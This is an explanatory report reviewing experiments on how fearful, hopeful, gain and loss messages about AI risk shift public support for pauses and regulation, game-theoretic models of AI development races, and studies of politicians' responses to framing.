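In 2023, the same company tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and 58, 61 and 60 percent of people supported the pause. These results suggest that small changes in wording do not always affect support much. AI has changed a great deal since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current support.

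Support for a pause can look just as high today. In autumn 2025, 64 percent of 2,000 American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the same poll, 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised an open letter calling for a pause. Its question also made a pause easy to support, because opposing one might seem to mean accepting unsafe technology.

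### Fearful and hopeful articles

Fear and hope may each increase support for a different policy. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival.) Three groups each read a different article warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control, and a control group read no article. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

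The fearful article raised people's estimates of the danger the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9 percent rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it as extremely low. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

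The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

The results were different for the question of whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support relative to the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear.

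A feeling of hope does not seem to explain the hopeful article's slight lead either. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. But readers of the hopeful article thought regulation was more likely to work, and they found the article more credible. This resembles the threshold games, where people have a reason to pay only if they think their contribution can make a difference. A frightening message may need to include a believable solution if it is meant to win support for one.

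The same information could weaken support for a pause, because people who learn that researchers are making progress on safety may see less need to stop development. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for a new regulator might therefore need different messages, even if they agree about the danger.

The experiment compares emotions and does not test loss against gain, because the hopeful article contained facts about safety efforts that the fearful one left out, and all three articles described a catastrophe to prevent. Each emotion also had only one article, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also urges caution because the dissertation is unpublished and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. With roughly 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could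 easily have missed a smaller advantage for either hope or fear.

Both the fearful and the hopeful article also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risks in the next six months. Any strong emotion seemed to help, which suggests that a dull message may get less attention than one with the wrong tone.

### Good news and bad news about AI

Some researchers label messages about AI as "gain" or "loss" but give each group different facts. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested good and bad news about AI's effects on the environment with 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much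 electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total electricity use could grow to match that of countries such as the Netherlands or Sweden. A control group read neither.

Brodeur and colleagues describe these as gain-framed and loss-framed messages, but the messages contain two different facts, that AI can save energy in buildings and that running AI takes a lot of electricity. Gain and loss versions of the same fact would be "AI could save 8 percent of the energy buildings use" and "Without AI, buildings will waste 8 percent of the energy they use."

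Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each message moved the average answer from the control group's.

| Outcome | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
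| Expected use of AI chatbots in the next six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The messages changed beliefs far more than they changed support for regulation. Average belief differed by about 50 points between people who read good news and those who read bad news, while support for regulation differed by about ten. One reason may be that people already favoured regulation. The control group averaged about 42 on the scale, so many people may have had settled views.

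The evidence that bad news raised support for regulation is also fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The result would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

Support for subsidies rose much more after the good news, probably because the news was about energy savings in buildings and the subsidies would pay for technology that produces those savings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this explanation. If it is right, a warning about AI may do little to raise support for a policy unless people can see how the policy would reduce that particular danger. The lack of such a connection may also explain why the climate videos in Italy did not raise contributions in the game.

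Half of the messages cited a scientist and half cited the news media, but the effects were about the same for almost every outcome.

Bad news about AI changed people's expectations more than good news did in an experiment from May 2024. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article about either its benefits or its risks. The articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. For example, one group read that AI would give students personalised teaching, while the other read that students might stop learning to write. The article about benefits made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.4 points more positive on a seven-point scale, and the article about risks made them 0.8 points more negative.

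The article about risks raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the article about benefits did not significantly reduce it. The experiment again compared different claims, not two descriptions of the same claim, and its articles mostly covered everyday harms rather than catastrophe.

Shorter messages may change support even less. In an earlier experiment, 58 percent of people who read no message supported developing AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read a sentence about AI's benefits and 55 percent among those who read that AI could bring many dangers and even the end of humanity.

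Loss framing may have a stronger effect on attitudes than on behaviour. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies on environmental decisions, which found that emphasising harm had more effect on what people reported about themselves, including their attitudes. The gloomy climate messages described earlier showed a similar gap between intentions and contributions.

### Do warnings of extinction put people off?

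Human extinction may be too remote from most people's lives for warnings about it to make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

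Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed most to older people and Donald Trump voters.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these tendencies affect messages about AI. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed rare, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports about young people who died after talking to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the latest of these reports, in August 2025.

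The test ranks topics, so it does not show how much any message would change support. Someone who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to choose some as the least compelling. The test also had no control group, and people may misjudge what would persuade them. German officials misjudged how other people would respond to a reproachful appeal about a crisis.

One weak message can also lower a whole theme's score when the theme has only three messages. A message about someone who used AI as a therapist and began to doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, people would have chosen the mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The existential-risk messages did badly as a group, but better-written ones might have ranked higher.

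The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, which gives them an interest in the results. That interest does not obviously favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction. They take extinction risk seriously, and they argue against a message that many people who share that concern have used.

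The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning group, found nearly the opposite ranking when it instead asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction, people becoming weaker or more dependent, and the concentration of power. People may think extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but mentioning it may still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition about AI in general. The fearful article in the Oxford experiment also raised support for a pause, so people do not simply reject frightening messages about AI.

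Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its possible benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the participants lived in the US and the UK, and the present harms included discrimination and misinformation.

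Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them disregard present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Like the work of Trippenbach and colleagues, these experiments compared different topics rather than different descriptions of one danger. They also mainly measured concern, not willingness to support a particular policy. Still, they suggest that campaigners can warn about both subjects, because a warning about one need not reduce concern about the other.

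Support for action on jobs or children may not lead to restraint on the most dangerous AI systems. A law that protects teenagers from chatbots, for example, might do nothing to slow the development of more capable models. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that safety tests, independent audits and liability rules could reduce both kinds of risk, so concern about everyday harms could build support for broader laws. But they accept that politicians could instead respond with age limits or other narrow measures.

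### Would support survive a price?

Unlike a player in a collective-risk game, someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down gives up nothing by saying so. But slowing AI could mean higher prices, the loss of useful services, or a foreign rival taking the lead. How many people would still support a slowdown depends on how much they would lose and how much safety they think they would gain.

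Many Americans want both human control of AI and technological innovation, which may conflict. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 80 percent of American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer say it of competing with China. The first two shares add up to about 130 percent, so at least about 30 percent of adults must hold both views. The survey does not show which goal they would give up if they had to choose.

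For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose one proposal from each pair of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

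People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was about four times as strong as either the preference for governments over companies or the preference for international over national rules. It was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

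A 12-point gap is a clear preference, but far from the overwhelming support that some polls seem to show. When people rate human control by itself, about eight in ten call it highly important. When they have to choose between safety and innovation, a large minority of their choices favour innovation. The two questions are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that support for safety is less firm than it appears in polls that don't mention what people might have to give up for it.

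Even in this experiment, the trade-off was abstract, because participants could choose safety over innovation without reading that they would pay more for a service or lose access to one. Some may have thought that regulation would cost only technology companies, and others that they would benefit little from faster innovation.

People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as did those who expected AI to affect them personally. This is a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not change how risky people thought AI was. If people's views about risk did cause the preference, a warning that worried them more could also make them more willing to give up some innovation. People with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation, perhaps because they expect to benefit more from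 AI. Many people who make decisions about AI belong to this group.

In Brodeur's experiment, bad news about AI's energy use made people say they would use chatbots less. This would be a small personal sacrifice, but they were only predicting their own behaviour. The bad news had no significant effect on whether people wanted AI-enabled thermostats, refrigerators or washing machines, or whether they planned to buy a chatbot subscription. Only 397 people answered the question about cancelling a subscription, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the bad news affected their answers.

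AI also competes with other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer to put their money or vote toward another issue.

A survey could measure how much people would pay for slower AI development by showing each person a randomly chosen price. Some would read that it would add $5 a month to their bills, and others would read $20 or $50. If support fell only from 64 percent to 60 percent at the highest price, the public's concern would be fairly robust. If it fell to 30 percent, many people who now say that AI is moving too fast would want it to slow down only if someone else paid. Even these answers might overstate support, because nobody would have to pay.

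Naming the cost of restraint could also change the effect of a warning. The cost is a smaller but more certain loss than the catastrophe, so loss aversion could reduce support for restraint as well as increase it. Opponents of regulation can use loss framing too, by warning that a slowdown would put jobs, services or national advantages at risk. A test that shows people only the warning about AI may therefore overestimate how well it would work in a real debate.

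The risk that a rival country will take the lead is harder to put into a survey, because it depends on what other countries do. According to Ortutay and Sanders, President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. People who support a pause may imagine that every country will join it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American participants had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while Chinese participants preferred national rules. They did not ask participants whether they would accept restraint at home if a rival refused to slow down.

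Pollsters could ask separately about a pause that China also observes and a pause that only the US observes. Someone could reasonably support the first and oppose the second without changing her mind about how dangerous AI is. In an ordinary poll about slowing AI, she might count as a supporter of both.

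## Do AI companies and governments face a collective-risk dilemma?

AI companies and governments face a collective-risk dilemma if they believe that racing to build advanced AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that would ruin them too. Each would then do best to hold back as long as the others did. But a developer that thinks the danger is small has good reason to race. The AI dilemma is harder than the laboratory game in one respect, because a developer that races can also take customers, profits or power from those that hold back.

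### How AI competition differs from the laboratory game

| Feature | The 2008 climate game | Competition over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for restraint | Each player, from her own €40 | The company or country that slows down, and people who would have used its products sooner |
| What a defector gains | The money she keeps | A lead over those that hold back |
| Who bears the loss | The six players | Everyone, including billions of people with no say in the decision |
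| Is the danger point known? | Yes, €120 | No |
| Is one reckless participant enough? | No, the others can make up the difference | Possibly, if a single system could cause the catastrophe |
| Can participants see one another's restraint? | Yes, after every round | Only partly, because companies use new models internally before releasing them |
| Do they agree on the probability of disaster? | Yes, the experimenter states it | No |

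In the climate game, a generous player risks only wasting her money, because players who give nothing don't take anything from her. A company that slows down also risks losing its position to a rival. Careful developers may be unable to compensate for a reckless one, as in games where the lowest contribution determines the group's outcome. Nobody knows how much restraint would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

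Even experts disagree widely about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the rest put the chance lower.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers are each worth 100 if both hold back. If one races alone, it gains 25 more, but it creates a disaster with probability p that leaves both with nothing. On average, the racer ends with 125 × (1 − p). A developer that cares only about this average should therefore hold back, when its rival does, only if

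p ≥ 25 / 125 = 20 percent

The required probability depends on what the developer has and what it could gain. If racing alone would add 100 instead of 25, p would have to be at least 50 percent. A struggling company worth 10 that could gain 90 would race unless p was at least 90 percent.

Whether to hold back also depends on how bad the disaster is. A bankrupt company is worth nothing, but a government may regard human extinction as far worse than losing a race. If the government values the disaster at −375 instead of zero, it should hold back once p reaches 25/500, or 5 percent.

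Now suppose the rival is already racing. If there is no disaster, a developer that holds back falls to 75, because the rival's lead comes at its expense, while two developers that both race are worth 100 each, because neither gets ahead. The developer's best choice therefore depends on how much danger the second racer adds. The table assumes that each racer creates a separate chance p of disaster.

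| p | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 | 112.5 | 67.5 | 81 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 22 percent | 100 | 97.5 | 58.5 | 60.8 | Do the same as the other |
| 30 percent | 100 | 87.5 | 52.5 | 49 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

At 10 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since both developers race although both would be better off if both held back. At 22 percent, it is a coordination problem in which both holding back and both racing are equilibria. Above 25 percent, each developer does best by holding back, even if the other races.

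But a second racer may add no danger, for example if only the leading system can cause the disaster. If both developers race, each then ends with 100 × (1 − p) on average, while one that holds back alone ends with 75 × (1 − p). Unless disaster is certain, a developer whose rival races does better by racing too, because holding back gives up 25 without making anyone safer.

Even so, a higher p makes restraint easier to sustain. When p is 30 percent, a developer holds back only if it is at least 58 percent sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 38 percent when p is 40 percent. A larger risk has a similar effect in the climate game.

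### When developers hold different estimates

If one developer puts p at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent, the less worried one races whatever the other does. If the more worried developer thinks that joining would add a separate 40 percent risk, it does better to stay out, because it averages 45 by staying out and 36 by racing. If it thinks that joining would add no danger, it races too, because racing then averages 60, so a company can be sincerely alarmed about AI and still race.

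Agreement is harder with more developers. Suppose ten developers independently estimate p, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 15 and 45 percent. The average estimate is 30 percent, above the 20 percent needed for restraint. But there is an 84 percent chance that at least one developer's estimate is below 20 percent, and that developer would race even if all the others held back. A warning that persuades most developers may therefore achieve little if it does not persuade the least worried one.

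### Changing beliefs and changing words

A message that raises a developer's estimate of p from 10 to 30 percent lowers the value of racing alone from 112.5 to 87.5. If the rival is holding back, restraint then becomes the better choice, even for a developer who is not loss-averse. A message that replaces "a 30 percent chance of losing everything" with "a 70 percent chance of keeping everything" gives no new information.

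Wording could still matter if it changes the reference point. Suppose a company's directors take as their reference point the 100 they will have if everyone holds back. Racing then means either a gain of 25 or a loss of 100. With λ at 2 and the same simplifications as before, they will race only if p is below about 11 percent, instead of 20 percent.

Suppose instead that they already count on winning and take 125 as their reference point. Holding back is then a certain loss of 25, while racing is a gamble that might lose 125. Loss aversion no longer affects the choice, because neither option offers a gain, but people's tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss favours racing. With the exponent of 0.71 used earlier, they will race if p is below about 32 percent.

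In this example, wording can change the directors' decision only if they put p between about 11 and 32 percent. At 5 percent they race under either description, and at 50 percent they hold back under either, provided the rival does too. These figures come from measurements of individuals, and nobody has shown that companies or governments judge losses in the same way.

A public warning can also change what each developer expects of the other. Suppose two developers racing is no more dangerous than one, and both put p at 30 percent. A developer that is 50 percent sure its rival will hold back will race, but one that is 70 percent sure will hold back too. A warning that each knows the other has accepted could raise their confidence enough for both to hold back, without changing either's estimate of the danger.

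### Races that reward cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

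If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, cutting safety slightly has two effects. It raises the chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. It also adds danger in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this is larger

When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity (e) lowers that probability to zero.

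Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the teams take no risks if they know nothing about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, the probability of disaster is 33 percent. It rises to 42 percent if each also knows the other's, because a leader that sees a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead.

That result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

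e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. Risk generally rises with m. Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when m is high (above about 6 in one example). At lower values, this knowledge makes the race safer on average, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

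Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Even a false warning that a rival is ahead can therefore speed up a race.

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that a disaster can be no worse than losing the race. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 in a winner-takes-all contest. A catastrophe inflicts a loss of C on every state, and C can be any size.

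By their formulas, if the states are equally capable and the contest is highly predictable, a state will match a rival's pause once C reaches about 1.6, but C must reach about 8.9 before it will pause while the rival races. Between these values, it is an equilibrium for both states to pause and also for both to race. With more uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing is less likely to secure victory.

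### When the danger is private

Some race models are not collective-risk dilemmas. In the evolutionary model that Han and colleagues present in *To regulate or not* (2019), taking precautions uses up resources and slows a developer down, while skipping them risks a setback. That setback harms only the developer that skipped them, not its rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a game of this kind with 338 people. In each round, two "companies" each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the leader won 100 points. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

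Unsafe choices were no less common when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of a player's next one. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

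The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. That choice carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk was 90 percent, and 7 percent when it was 60 percent. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a small lead can tempt people, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to a large shared danger.

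### How much of the problem is the prize?

The climate game has no prize for finishing ahead of the others, which may be a serious omission. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and carries a 4 percent chance.

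Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to race at that speed. The model is more useful for separating two reasons to race: each company wants the prize for arriving first, and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share closed by removing the prize depends on which reason is removed first, and it averages 65 percent over both orders. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

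If only one company adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than if every company had to adopt it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

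### When companies can respond to each other

Companies can change speed when they see what a rival does, which the models with a single decision ignore. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and danger begins when the leading company moves ahead of it. A company's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If h summarises the danger of racing as a single rate, there are three cases:

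- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race.
- If h is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

When g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is (1 − g) × β wide, so trust matters over a wider range of dangers when one company's progress harms the other more.

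Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if companies discover cheating quickly enough. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge can make races more dangerous, because Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose only once, whereas these companies can see a rival break its restraint and respond. Outside evaluators who confirm that a company has slowed down may therefore help even where publishing exact capabilities would not.

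In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion for companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each company sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a predictable point. If each sees it only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Racing until disaster is the only outcome when each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

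### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination problem or neither?

Some people who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma argue that if one country does not build advanced AI, a rival will. On this view, a country gains by racing whether or not its rival holds back, and a country that stops alone gives its rival an advantage. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this argument, attributes it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among others.

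Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals might go to war to prevent one another from getting it, and a hurried developer might lose control of it. States that care most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and mainly need to trust each other to achieve it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it cannot treat their behaviour as fixed. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, as players in a coordination problem would.

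However, a greater danger may not stop a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, and smaller disasters will not deter them while the winner still takes everything. One possible reason, shown in the worked example, is that holding back protects nobody if a rival is already racing and a second racer adds no danger.

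But this is an argument only against stopping unilaterally. It does not show that a country should race against a rival that has stopped, and in the example the country should not race against such a rival once p reaches 20 percent. Those who favour racing can reply that a country cannot be sure its rival has stopped. That is a strong objection to an agreement without inspections, but a weaker one if each side could detect cheating in time to respond.

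Others could reject both descriptions because they think catastrophe is unlikely or delay is costly. Suppose faster progress makes each developer worth 110 if both race, instead of 100 if both hold back. If the total chance of disaster is below about 9 percent, both earn more on average by racing, so they face no dilemma. There is also no dilemma in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when the danger is low enough that companies only race, or in the climate game at 10 percent risk.

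Delay may not reduce the danger. In Gan's model, slowing down helps because safety research catches up in the meantime. If researchers made no progress during the delay, the world would just be exposed to dangerous systems for more months. People who want a slowdown therefore need to show both that the danger is large and that the extra time would produce useful safety work.

Advocates of slowing down can argue that developers' earnings are the wrong measure of whether a race is worthwhile. Two companies may both profit from a race that has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, while the public, which bears almost all of that risk, would be better off if they slowed down. Defenders of speed can reply that developers' earnings also leave out most of the benefits of earlier medicines and cheaper services, which go to the public. If both companies profit from racing but the public loses on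 balance, the companies have no dilemma with each other, and building trust between them would not help. Someone would have to change their payoffs, for example by making them liable for the danger they create.

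## Do warnings of catastrophe make AI companies and governments hold back?

No experiment has tested whether loss wording makes AI companies or governments slow down, and we can't tell from their conduct in 2026. Politicians react to gain and loss wording about as strongly as other people do. But the best-known effect of loss wording is that people take more risks, and a leader may see either racing or restraint as the riskier choice. Leaders are also warned that a rival will win the race, which gives them a reason not to hold back.

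### Politicians and the disease problem

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to members of parliament (MPs) and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The table shows how many chose the gamble over the certain result. The figures for MPs and citizens are estimates from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

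| Who decided | Chose the gamble after reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble after reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 28 percent | 78 percent |
| 154 MPs | 41 percent | 80 percent |
| 1,557 citizens | 36 percent | 71 percent |

The wording moved MPs by 39 points and citizens by 35, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Other studies also found that political experience does not remove the effect, though it may weaken it. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) found that framing effects persisted among elected politicians. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch MPs departed from strict rationality in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

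A larger review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer also suggests that leaders and the public respond alike. Kertzer collected experiments run on both groups and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of these experiments had no detectable effect on either group, so there was little to compare. The public responded significantly in just 28 of the comparisons that Guntermann and Lenz kept, and politicians and officials responded differently in 12 of those.

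Politicians and the public look more alike in comparisons that test well-known psychological biases, as the disease problem does, than in other comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz count differences between the groups in 5 of the 24 comparisons that tested such a bias and in 27 of the other 66, before any correction for the number of tests. So it is fairly safe to assume that politicians respond to gain and loss wording as the public does, but less safe to assume that they respond the same way to a particular argument about AI.

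Answering to voters may also change how much risk politicians take. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that voters would judge the decision made them gamble more, but only if they planned to run again. The national MPs showed no such effect. About half of them read that their own country faced the disease and that they sat on the committee choosing the response, while the rest read about a foreign country. The first group gambled slightly less, but the difference was not significant.

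Politicians may judge losses by something other than the harm a warning describes. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting MPs' reference points. A leader who hears that AI could kill millions may still judge the options by their effect on the next election.

### Which choice is the gamble?

Suppose a country's AI industry is worth $600 billion, and a treaty that limits AI would cost it $400 billion for certain. If the country refuses the treaty and races, it has a one-in-three chance of losing nothing and a two-in-three chance of a disaster that destroys the whole industry. An adviser could describe the treaty as losing $400 billion or as saving $200 billion. If MPs answered as they did about the disease, 59 percent would choose the treaty when told what it saves but only 20 percent when told what it loses, so loss wording would work against restraint.

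The prediction reverses if officials see restraint as the gamble. They might believe that the current race will certainly do serious harm, while a treaty has some chance of preventing all of it if rivals comply. Loss wording should then make the treaty more attractive. Nobody has tested either version on politicians, whose answers might also depend on what they expected rival governments to do.

A leader who has already invested heavily in AI may find it harder to stop. Sheffer and colleagues asked MPs whether to spend another $100 million on a loan programme that had failed to recover its original $500 million. About 84 percent of MPs said yes, compared with 71 percent of citizens, which Sheffer and colleagues interpret as a stronger tendency to keep funding past mistakes. However, MPs were no more likely to say yes when the programme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million.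 The MPs may instead have trusted the officials in the example, who predicted that the extra money would recover everything.

### Executives and negotiators

The evidence on business decisions is older and more disputed. Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999), in *Breaking the frame*, presented a strategic business decision in either positive or negative terms. They concluded that framing probably matters in company strategy, and that people could limit its influence by first drawing a map of the causes and effects. Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, replied that the experiment supported neither conclusion. In their own work, the bias disappeared when people with managerial experience were told to think harder.

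If Wright and Goodwin are right, wording should have little effect on a board that spends weeks on a decision. But neither team studied a situation like an AI race, in which a company's best choice depends on whether its competitors will hold back.

The wording of a warning can matter only if leaders take the warning in. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested this in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations. Each policymaker estimated how likely different amounts of warming were by 2100, saw major climate models' forecasts for a given path of emissions, and then estimated again.

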